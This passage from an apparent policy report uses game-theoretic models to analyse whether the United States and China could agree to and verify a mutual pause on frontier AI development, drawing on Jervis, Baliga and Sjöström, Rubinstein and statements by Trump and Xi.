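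A lead in the race can divide two states that agree about everything else. In an example using the LessWrong essay's values (V = 1, L = 1 and D = 9), one state has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, and both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent. The race is then worth 0.12 to the leader and −1.02 to the follower, which puts the leader in deadlock and the follower in a prisoner's dilemma. The follower would sign an enforceable pause, but the leader would refuse it until the perceived risk rose above about 6 percent.

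In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is keen to pause. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the lead. Cancelling the footrace takes away the leading runner's prize, whereas a leader that pauses in their model keeps its place and will probably win later. The terms of a real pause could therefore decide which government objects. A ban on systems beyond the present frontier would let the follower catch up legally, and the leader would lose its advantage. A freeze on all frontier work in both countries would preserve the gap, and the follower might object that the treaty only delayed its defeat.

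Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before, for instance because better AI speeds up work on its successor. They point out that evenly placed rivals gain least from the next step, since the other side can match it. But momentum also makes a truce harder to keep, because a state that cheated in secret would take several increasingly valuable steps without its rival matching them.

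Their truce would be a frontier AI laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. Each government would then need to check only that the other had no better models than the joint laboratory's.

### Paying the follower in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks at a bargain that could work because one state is ahead. In the model, both states accumulate knowledge about AI, and any discovery may produce transformative AI and end the contest. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both sides. The leader can share its older discoveries with the follower if the follower does no research of its own. If either breaks the bargain, they race from then on.

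*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race. If the gap is two discoveries, both states accept the bargain. If it is three or more, the leader refuses to pay because it expects to win anyway.

The result depends on how much ordinary advances in AI are worth. If they are worth little, a distant follower gives up, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race. If they are worth a great deal, no gap will prevent one. If their value is in between, the gap must be neither too small nor too large, and higher stakes can help prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from defeat in their example from 4 to 1, the follower would concede at any distance, but the leader is no longer worried enough to share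 anything.

Sharing discoveries with a rival may keep it out of the race when paying it would not. If the leader only paid, its lead would grow each year until it could safely stop paying. The follower would foresee this and race while it still had a chance. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the follower's threat to resume racing remains credible and the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

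Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Several countries close to building such weapons objected, and the final text also promised help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving this help were more likely to pursue weapons, but also evidence that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

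A bargain of this kind can win over states that assurances cannot, because it changes payoffs as well as beliefs. The follower gets more from holding back (a higher S), and the leader does not have to give up T. The bargain stops one of the two racers, but it is not a pause, because the leader continues towards transformative AI, just as the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

### Followers that gamble and followers that give up

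A state that trails the leader and has no bargain with it may be more dangerous than one that is level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, compares three positions near the end of a footrace. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and need not cheat, while those who are hopelessly behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner.

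In their model, each state can deploy a technology immediately or wait until it understands it better. A state's enmity is how much it loses if its rival wins, which is always less than it would lose in a shared disaster. The follower deploys an immature system only if its enmity is high and the system has a good chance of working. In those conditions, the risk of disaster falls when the follower catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too crude to win with, the follower waits, and catching up raises the risk.

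The follower in Roussel and colleagues' model never gives up in this way, however far behind it falls. A racer in that model can cause a catastrophe only by winning, so a follower with almost no chance of winning risks almost nothing by trying. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a failed attempt can also cause a catastrophe. That seems more realistic for AI, since a state could lose control of a system that was not the most advanced in the world.

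A forum post, *Pause from behind losing heroically*, goes further and recommends that the follower stop first. Even a state that cannot win can make catastrophe less likely. If it stops and proves that it has stopped, the leader can slow down to reduce the danger and still win. Suppose the follower's loss is 1 if it is defeated and 9 if there is a catastrophe. If its restraint lets the leader cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, the follower's expected loss falls from 2.6 to 1.8.

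The conditions are demanding. The follower must be sure that it has no chance of winning, and it must think the leader's victory less bad than an AI beyond anyone's control. If it considers the two equally bad, it gains nothing by stopping. The leader must be able to see that the follower has stopped, and be confident that it could restart in time if the follower did. It must also want the extra safety, because a leader that thought the risk was already negligible would carry on and win.

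The post's author has since largely abandoned the argument, and doubts that progress would be smooth enough for it to work or that a short pause would make superintelligence safe. If progress is uneven, Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a two-year lead on safety is also weaker, because the follower could erase the lead with a single breakthrough while the leader waited.

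## How sure a state must be of its rival

Two governments can still end up racing even if each would rather join a mutual pause than race alone. Each does better by pausing only if the other pauses too, and each must decide before knowing what the other will do. A government's required confidence, q*, is the lowest probability of its rival pausing at which the government does at least as well by pausing as by racing.

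### Calculating required confidence

Suppose a government thinks its rival will pause with probability q. It expects qR + (1 − q)S from pausing and qT + (1 − q)P from racing. Pausing is at least as good if

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

R − T is what the government gains by pausing, rather than racing, when its rival has stopped. P − S is what it loses by pausing when its rival has not. Solving for q gives

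q* = (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)]

In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, and no probability is high enough.

The table applies this formula to the LessWrong essay's model, with the gain from victory (V) at 1 and the loss from catastrophe (D) at 9. These figures, and all others in this section without a cited source, are this report's own calculations.

| Perceived risk (p) | q* if defeat costs 0.2 | q* if defeat costs 1 | q* if defeat costs 5 |
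|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 73% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | 32% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 7% | 11% | 27% |

Every cell in the table describes an assurance game, because every risk shown is above the threshold V/(V + D), which is 10 percent here. Crossing that threshold changes a government's behaviour very little at first. If its estimate of the risk rises from 9 to 11 percent, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, but with the cost of defeat at 1, the government still needs to be 90 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too.

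Fear of losing (L) does not affect that threshold, but it strongly affects how sure a government must be of its rival. At a risk of 20 percent, the required confidence is 44 percent when L is 1, 71 percent when L is 5, and 98 percent when L is 100. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about whether a treaty is safe to sign if one fears losing more than the other.

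Katzke and Futerman call q* the "critical probability" and say that it falls as the gap between a mutual pause and a mutual race widens. They infer that far-from-perfect verification could be enough, since a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous. Their rule holds if catastrophe widens the gap. Raising D from 9 to 99 at a risk of 20 percent cuts required confidence from 44 to 4 percent. Raising L from 1 to 5 also widens the gap, from 1.8 to 3.4, but required confidence goes up because the harm from pausing alone grows faster than the harm from a mutual race.

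The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint varies widely across the paper's own examples. The payoff table implies only 11 percent, once its two misplaced numbers are swapped. The figure is 90 percent in the example where the United States holds back only if the chance of China building superintelligence is below 10 percent.

### The cost of being exploited

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the outcome with payoff S, did more than anything else to keep states from cooperating. In his version of the stag hunt, a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can risk staying at his post.

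States differ in the same way. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, with strong powers on every side, would have been in grave danger by then. Jervis points out that a state that would suffer little from being cheated doesn't, in effect, have to choose at the same moment as its rival. It can cooperate, watch, and respond if the other side defects.

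The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Jervis quotes the advocates' reply: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The same disagreement exists over superintelligence. People who expect a rival's superintelligence to be decisive put L very high, so they require near certainty that the rival will pause, while those who expect nuclear deterrence to survive it can accept some risk of being cheated.

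Jervis suggests that a state can also make its rival less vulnerable, which lowers the confidence the rival needs to cooperate. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to leave a rival's nuclear deterrent secure. But a state that makes its rival safer gives up some ability to coerce it, and the rival may then feel safe enough to commit other hostile acts.

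Leaders also want to stay in power. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) describes a model they built with David Lucca, in which citizens support a leader whose choice was the best reply to what the rival did. In a full democracy, the leader needs the support of the median citizen, who wants to arm only if the rival does. In a "limited democracy", the leader loses power only by holding back while the rival arms. A dictator stays in power whatever either state does.

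Adding these political penalties to the LessWrong model changes q* considerably. Suppose the risk is 12 percent, defeat is a loss of 1 and staying in office is worth another 1 to the leader. The dictator still needs 81 percent confidence, while the leader of the limited democracy needs 90 percent and the leader of the full democracy needs 61 percent, since voters there would also punish an unprovoked race.

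### Risk dominance

An assurance game has two equilibria, so the states may not reach the mutual pause even though both prefer it. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing equilibria by how risky they are. In a game where both states have the same payoffs, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if its strategy is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the idea similarly, as roughly the best response to a uniform belief about the other player.

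The mutual pause is therefore risk-dominant if q* is below 50 percent, and the mutual race is risk-dominant if q* is above it. In the LessWrong model, the pause becomes risk-dominant when

p > (3V + L)/(3V + L + 2D)

If V and L are 1 and D is 9, the dividing line is about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, both governments would most like to pause together, but a government with no idea what its rival will do should race. Raising L to 5 moves the dividing line to 31 percent.

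Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason to treat risk dominance as more than a rule of thumb for players who cannot predict their opponent's choice. They studied global games, in which chance picks the payoffs and each player observes them with a slight private error. They showed that in games with two players and two strategies, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who keep eliminating strategies that cannot be best end up at the risk-dominant choice.

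Suppose each government estimates p with a small error and knows that its rival does too. A government whose estimate is below 10 percent will race whatever its rival does. A government whose estimate is 10.1 percent would pause only if it were about 99 percent confident that its rival would pause too. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 10 percent and that the rival will certainly race. The first government can therefore be little more than 50 percent confident that its rival will pause, so it races.

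Both governments can work this out, so a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10.2 percent must now expect any rival at or below 10.1 percent to race, and it races too. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate up to 18 percent, where an even chance that the rival will pause is just enough to justify pausing. Below that level, two governments that both prefer a mutual pause will race, even though each knows almost exactly how dangerous the other thinks AI is.

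The same logic could lead governments that put the danger above 18 percent to pause, but only if at some level of danger a government would pause even if its rival kept racing. The basic model has no such level short of certain catastrophe, so above 18 percent both racing and pausing remain possible. If two hurried programmes are sufficiently more dangerous than one, such a level exists, and the reasoning can extend from there to governments that see less danger.

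Real governments are unlikely to follow this chain of reasoning to the end, and their errors about AI are probably more than slight, since expert estimates of the risk differ widely. The result is most useful as a warning that two governments may need more than a shared preference for a pause when p is only a little above the threshold.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A government's confidence in its rival depends partly on what it thinks the rival believes about *it*. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed that no country had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and he said any country that objected was like the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. If the Soviet Union objected out of fear, a government that reasoned this way would take its fear as proof of hostile intent.

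A government can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as a nervous defender. Jervis says the British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. The policy that followed from this view helped to destroy Europe.

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that two sides talking through private channels may never become sure enough of each other, however long they talk. In his model, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. If it is the risky but more rewarding game, that player's computer automatically sends a message. The other computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on, with a small chance at each step that the message gets lost.

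The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses an example in which the safe game has a 51 percent chance. A player who receives no message knows that either the safe game came up or the first message was lost. The safe game is much more likely, so this player acts safely. A sender who gets no confirmation knows that either the original message or the reply was lost. Losing the original is slightly more likely, because the reply could be lost only if the original arrived. The sender therefore thinks there is at least an even chance that the other player will act safely, and acts safely too. The same argument applies to any number of messages, so fifty confirmations help no more than one.

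In an AI version, the safe game would have a low danger and racing would be dominant. If one government discovers that the danger is actually 12 percent and tells its rival, both would prefer a mutual pause. But q* is then 81 percent, so the slight chance that the last message did not arrive is enough to keep both racing. At a danger of 20 percent, q* is 44 percent, and near-even odds that the rival will pause are enough. Rubinstein's result therefore applies only if pausing, the risky choice, requires more than about 50 percent confidence.

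Rubinstein presents this as a paradox, since most people would surely act after the first few confirmations. He concludes in his abstract that knowing something, and knowing that the other side knows it, can be very different from common knowledge, where each side also knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. Leaders cannot create common knowledge through private letters if any of them might go missing, but they can create it with a joint announcement in front of both delegations, because each side sees the other hear it.

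### When a few committed racers are enough

Governments may be unsure what kind of rival they face, as well as whether a message arrived. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two states that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state c. A state that builds alone gains m, and one left unarmed against an armed rival loses u. (The paper's symbols for m and u are μ and d.) If neither builds, both get 0.

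Each state's c is private. A state with c below m is a committed racer, meaning it will build no matter what its rival does. A state with c between m and u is in an assurance game. For AI, c could include the danger a state sees in its own programme, so a more frightened government would have a higher c.

In an example, let u be 10, let c be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9, and let m be 0.09. Only 1 percent of possible governments are then committed racers. The spiral runs as follows:

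- The committed 1 percent build.
- A government with a cost slightly above 0.09 would hold back if it were sure of its rival. A 1 percent chance of losing 10 is enough to make it build, and about 2 percent of possible governments now do so.
- A 2 percent chance of facing an armed rival persuades governments with somewhat higher costs, and the share rises to about 3 percent.
- After about 25 steps, every possible government builds.

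In the only equilibrium, an arms race is certain, even though there is a 98 percent chance that both governments would have preferred to build nothing. A government with a cost of 8 would hold back if it were only 20 percent confident that its rival would too, but it cannot justify even that much confidence because it expects every government less worried than itself to build.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens for any positive m, however small, if F(c) × u is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It requires governments' possible costs to vary widely, with enough low-cost governments for fear to spread from one group to the next. If costs cluster around a single value well above m, there are too few low-cost governments and the spiral stops. It also stops if one state's preferences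 are common knowledge.

Baliga and Sjöström's condition differs from van Damme and Carlsson's. In a global game, the two sides observe the same facts with small errors, so their estimates are close. In the arms race model, the two sides' costs are independent, since they reflect each leader's priorities, domestic politics and access to technology. AI combines the two, because scientific evidence about the danger is available to everyone but governments react to it differently. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold even if the costs have a shared component, as long as they still differ enough.

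The model also assumes that every government would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. *The Hobbesian Trap* relaxes this assumption by letting the cost of arming exceed u for some governments. If costs run from 0 to 12, one government in six would stay unarmed even against an armed rival. With committed racers still at 1 percent, fear now leads fewer than 6 percent of governments to arm. A minority that would pause alone can therefore reassure the rest, provided their rivals know that such governments exist.

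### Talk that restores restraint

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in this model in which cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind no one, prevents most races. It does so even though every type of government, including the committed racer, wants its rival to stay unarmed and therefore has reason to profess peace. Baliga and Sjöström credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the argument that this incentive makes communication particularly hard in a stag hunt.

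It works by dividing governments into three groups. The "very tough" have the lowest costs and include all the committed racers. The "fairly tough" have higher costs, and the "normal" governments have the highest. The fairly tough say "Hawk" and everyone else says "Dove". If both say Hawk, neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both say Dove, the normal governments hold back and the very tough ones build.

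Each group has a reason to keep to its message. A very tough government says Dove because this gives it the best chance of arming against an unarmed rival. A normal government says Dove because it gets into fewer races that way. A fairly tough government says Hawk because it cares most about matching what its rival does, and saying Hawk lets it find out exactly what the rival will do. When the fairly tough governments identify themselves, they also stop fear from spreading through them to the normal governments.

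The chance of a race falls almost to zero if committed racers are rare enough, but they must be very rare. In the example where 1 percent of governments are committed racers, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives a 59 percent chance that neither state builds, up from zero. If one in a thousand are committed racers, the chance that neither builds is about 82 percent. The equilibrium also depends on both sides taking the messages seriously, since there is always another in which they ignore them and race.

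Two dovish governments can still be deceived. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British. British leaders couldn't tell how strong Hitler was but thought trusting him was worth the risk, and he signed treaties he never meant to keep.

Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that wants to race against a paused rival learns nothing from it that would change its choice. The value of a summit between two AI powers therefore depends on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and on how likely each thinks it is that the other would race regardless.

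### Signals that cost something

A government whose words aren't believed may have to give something up to prove its intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this in a 1997 article, "Game Theory and the Spiral Model". As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, some states in his model are "greedy" and want war while others are "security seekers" and want peace, and a state's early decisions about arming can reveal which it is. Because there are only two types, fear can't spread through a series of intermediate ones, so security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

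A signal is convincing only if a greedy state would lose more than it gained by copying it. The LessWrong model can illustrate this for AI with a frightened government that puts the risk at 20 percent and an unworried one that puts it at 5 percent, when V and L are 1 and D is 9. Each faces a rival that will pause if convinced of its good faith and race otherwise. The frightened government gains 1.8 by convincing its rival, because it gets a mutual pause instead of a mutual race. The unworried one gains 0.95, because it races alone instead of against its rival. A signal that lowered the sender's payoff by between 0.95 and 1.8 would therefore be worth sending only for the government that means to pause.

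Closing a large training centre in public could be such a signal. But the sender must be able to bear the loss, which may exceed 1.8 if the closure would also leave it behind in a resumed race. Jervis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a state risks little at each step and can check the other's conduct before the next. However, a greedy state can imitate good faith for a long time with little sacrifice, then cheat when the stakes are high enough. Small steps therefore suit a contest in which no single step is decisive, and believers in a sudden leap to superintelligence deny that AI is such a contest.

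### What inspection changes

Inspection works on what happens if trust proves to be misplaced. Let d be the probability that a state catches a cheating rival in time, after which both race. A state that races against a paused rival now expects

(1 − d)T + dP

and a state that pauses against a secret racer expects

(1 − d)S + dP

A state gains less by cheating and loses less when its rival cheats. In the LessWrong model, T (the payoff from cheating) is as far above P (the payoff when neither state pauses) as S (the payoff from being cheated) is below it, so together the two effects multiply the required confidence by 1 − d. The table keeps V and L at 1 and D at 9.

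| Perceived risk | No inspection | d = 50% | d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, q* = 42% |
| 12% | 81% | 41% | 16% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 9% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent, a government must be 81 percent confident that its rival will keep to a pause before pausing itself. With inspectors who catch cheating in time in four cases out of five, it needs to be only 16 percent confident. It could then pause even if it thought its rival would more likely than not cheat, because it would probably find out in time to be no worse off than in an open race.

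At 5 percent, inspection changes the game. A cheat who is never caught gets 0.5, and one who is always caught gets −0.45, the value of a mutual race. Cheating is worth less than an honest pause, at 0, once d exceeds about 53 percent. Above that level each state would rather pause if the other does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. (This is the earlier limit on a cheat's chance of breaking out, seen from the inspector's side.)

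With inspection, a greater fear of losing makes a pause easier. At a risk of 5 percent, raising L from 1 to 5 lowers the detection rate needed to escape the dilemma from 53 to about 18 percent, because the race that follows detection becomes much worse for the state. Without inspection, at a risk of 20 percent, the same rise in L made a pause harder. Inspection doesn't help in a deadlock, because the state prefers the open race that follows detection to a mutual pause.

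The calculation depends heavily on cheating being detected "in time", meaning that the race afterwards is as even as if nobody had cheated. If the cheat keeps a head start, it expects more than P and its victim expects less, so both effects shrink. False alarms can also end a pause. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, and each report restarts the race, even two honest states have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of keeping the pause for seven years.

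Inspection can also expose weakness. *The Hobbesian Trap* describes a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and a major power that may attack it. A fearful major power would attack if it believed the country was armed, and a greedy one if it believed the country was unarmed. If the small country does not know which it faces, ambiguity about its weapons may deter both. Compulsory inspection ends that ambiguity and provokes one or the other, so it can be bad for peace. The closest parallel in AI is a state far behind its rivals, who overestimate it. Proof that it has paused might reassure a fearful rival but tempt a greedy one.

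### Whether an assurance game needs enforcement

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty on superintelligence would probably not need enforcement. They are responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that states be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They argue that rational states in a trust dilemma would not build superintelligence as long as they trusted each other even to a limited extent. Verification might be needed mainly at the start to establish trust, which would then grow as states saw each other comply.

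The claim is correct as a statement about equilibrium. When R exceeds T, no state wants to break a mutual pause, so no penalty is needed to sustain it. A state that discovers a violation does need to resume racing, but it does so to protect itself. Its threat to resume is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

A penalty for racing can help even where it isn't necessary. Suppose a state that raced while its rival paused would lose a further 1, for example through sanctions. At a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, the confidence each state needs that the other will pause would fall from 81 to 42 percent. The penalty also makes each state less tempted to race and more confident that its rival will pause.

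Penalties also protect a treaty if a government changes its mind. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, however much they value the status quo. If a new government lowered its estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 percent, it would move from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that relied on goodwill would fail. A treaty with penalties and a detection rate of 80 percent would still be worth keeping for that government, provided it trusted its rival. Enforcement is therefore useful even in an assurance game, because the game may not last, or one side may have misjudged which game the other is in.

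Katzke and Futerman's own argument includes a penalty for building superintelligence. They say that once leaders understood the danger, the "specter" of war between a state that built it and its adversaries might be enough enforcement. A state that holds back because it fears an attack is responding to enforcement, even if no treaty provides for it. They also accept that no realistic promise between states could outweigh the stakes when survival is in question, so states would have to rely mostly on verification.

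### How much inspection a state will accept

The trade-off between transparency and security that Katzke and Futerman take from Coe and Vaynman limits how good inspection can be. Inspectors checking that an army does not have one kind of weapon may discover which kinds it does have, and a state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. Coe and Vaynman regard this as the main reason arms control is so rare.

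The LessWrong model gives a rough limit on how much inspection a state will accept. A state will agree to inspection in exchange for a mutual pause only if revealing its secrets harms it by less than R − P, the benefit of pausing over racing. With V and L at 1 and D at 9, that benefit is 0.45 at a risk of 5 percent, 1.08 at 12 percent and 1.8 at 20 percent, compared with a loss of 1 from losing a race that ends without catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman are thus right that a large enough danger makes states willing to reveal a good deal. But the trade-off is harshest when perceived risk is low, because a government then needs good inspection to make a pause worth keeping but will tolerate very little intrusion to get it.

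The technology matters as much as the danger. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and that they learn more than they need to when the technology is widespread.

Katzke and Futerman think a ban limited to superintelligence would largely avoid both problems. States could reduce the exposure further by separating the chips that train the largest models from those that run military systems. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips could add to the evidence, so that a cheater would have to evade all of them.

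Vaynman and Volpe themselves are less hopeful. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are often functionally identical and effective monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, through measures such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. The cartel would not stop anyone from developing AI, but it might bring AI out of the dead zone so that inspectors could later check compliance with a stricter agreement.

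The two judgements are compatible because Katzke and Futerman want to forbid a technology that does not exist and that no economy depends on, while Vaynman and Volpe are writing about AI that companies sell and armies use. A pause on systems beyond the present frontier has features of both cases. It would cover large training runs, which are fairly easy to see, but those runs produce the next version of products already in use across both economies, often using the same data centres and staff. Inspectors would have to distinguish work on a forbidden model from work on a permitted one, and letting them look closely enough to do so would reveal much of a state's AI industry.

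## Which game Washington and Beijing appear to be playing

How much inspection the United States and China would accept depends on which game each government is in, and we can infer little about that from the fact that both are racing. The race is evidence against harmony, in which a state would have stopped, and against chicken, in which one of two racers would do better to give way. It is consistent with the other three games, including the assurance game, in which a state still races if it distrusts its rival.

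Suppose an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to be in any of these three games, and that a government in an assurance game has an 80 percent chance of distrusting its rival enough to race. Seeing the government race lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that it is in an assurance game from 33 percent to 29 percent. Watching it race for another ten years would add little evidence, because a government that distrusts its rival this year will probably distrust it next year too.

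### Conduct that would tell the games apart

Other kinds of behaviour would be more informative.

| Evidence | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a credible offer of a verified, enforceable joint pause | Refuses, or asks for something in return | Accepts | Accepts |
| Spending on verification | Little, except to look willing | Pays to watch the rival but would rather not be watched | Pays to watch the rival and to prove its own restraint |
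| Reason for not pausing | Wants the technology or the lead | Wants the lead and distrusts the rival | Distrusts the rival |
| Conduct once sure that the rival has stopped | Races on | Races on unless it expects a penalty | Stops |

A state's response to the offer can distinguish deadlock from the other two games, but not a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, because in both of those the state prefers a joint pause to a joint race and would sign. Its behavior differs between those two games only once it is sure that its rival has stopped, which seldom happens.

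Attitudes to inspection are the next best evidence. A government that hopes to cheat wants weak inspection of its own laboratories, while one that fears being cheated has reason to let inspectors in if that persuades its rival to pause. But either may refuse inspection to protect military secrets, so refusal alone is weak evidence. A government that refused inspectors but funded research into less intrusive methods would look more like an assurance player than one that refused them and funded no such research.

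A conditional refusal to pause is weaker evidence of which game a government is playing than a flat refusal. A government that is confident its rival won't stop can safely say that it would stop if its rival did. A flat refusal is more informative because a government that wants its rival to stop has reason to keep the possibility of a joint pause open, but it may also be an opening position in negotiations.

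The offer also has to be credible. A government that rejects what it takes for a trick has shown only that it suspects one.

### Trump on winning and extinction

In September 2026, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he didn't "have any" such concerns, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Faces 'AI Capitalism' Backlash After Dismissing Fears Over 'Killer' Tech* (2026). He was concerned that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win. Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026) ("My focus is beating China") reports that he put the American lead at about a year, which he considered a long time.

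Taken literally, the answer implies that the perceived risk of catastrophe (p) is zero. Racing against a paused rival is then worth the whole gain from victory (V), so T exceeds R and the United States is not in an assurance game. It is in either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, depending on how safe Trump thinks the lead is. As in the footrace, a president who thinks his country has a 90% chance of winning should prefer an open race to a joint pause unless defeat would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. His confidence in the lead therefore suggests a deadlock, but his fear of the "very bad position" suggests a prisoner's dilemma.

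Trump's better-known remark is weaker evidence of which game he is playing. On September 13, a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The question was about restraint by American companies, not a halt that also bound China, so his answer indicates only that he prefers racing to pausing alone (P > S), a preference found in all three games.

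Trump also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. This argument resembles Aschenbrenner's view that a leader with a comfortable margin has room to be careful, and it makes racing alone look even better compared with a joint pause.

At times he has spoken as if there were some risk. On the same trip to Ireland he said "we can put guardrails" on AI and denied downplaying the danger, though he also said his critics were raising "things that won't happen". At a summit in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI.) A president could say all of this whether he put the risk at 1 percent or 9 percent. Neither estimate would put him in an assurance game if he considered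 catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, because the risk would then have to exceed 10 percent.

Scott Bessent's reason for not pausing, "because the Chinese won't pause", fits an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma better than a deadlock. A deadlock is still possible, because he evidently did not expect China to pause and so could have given this reason even if Washington would not pause either way.

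### Xi on loss of control

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026). He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

He did not propose slowing down. Most of the speech was about the benefits of AI, which he called a "rare, historic opportunity". He wanted more open-source development and wider use across industry, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

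Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. He had raised loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts the remark shows that Chinese leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to widen the meaning of human control to include preserving human judgement and power. A leader worried mainly about these things might think that rules on how people use AI would address them better than a halt to frontier development.

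Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and gave it more prominence as they neared the frontier. There are at least two possible explanations. The government may have concluded that its own systems could now be dangerous, which would raise its p. Or it may want to reassure foreign customers and governments to gain sales and influence, which would not change its p. Lu doesn't choose between these explanations, but she observes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build their products. Strict limits on its own leading developers would be better evidence of fear than the speech, because they would require China to give something up.

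Xi did not say how likely he thinks catastrophe is, and his speech is consistent with estimates that would put China in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Suppose China thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning an open race, considers defeat as bad as victory is good (V and L both 1), and considers catastrophe nine times as bad as defeat (D = 9). Suppose also that China would lose 0.5 in growth and other ordinary benefits from a joint pause. It would then be in a deadlock if it put the risk of catastrophe below about 3 percent, in a prisoner's dilemma between 3 and 15 percent, and in an assurance game above 15 percent.

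### The proposal that Beijing rejected

At first glance, China seems to have flatly rejected September's calls for a slowdown. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" the day before, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

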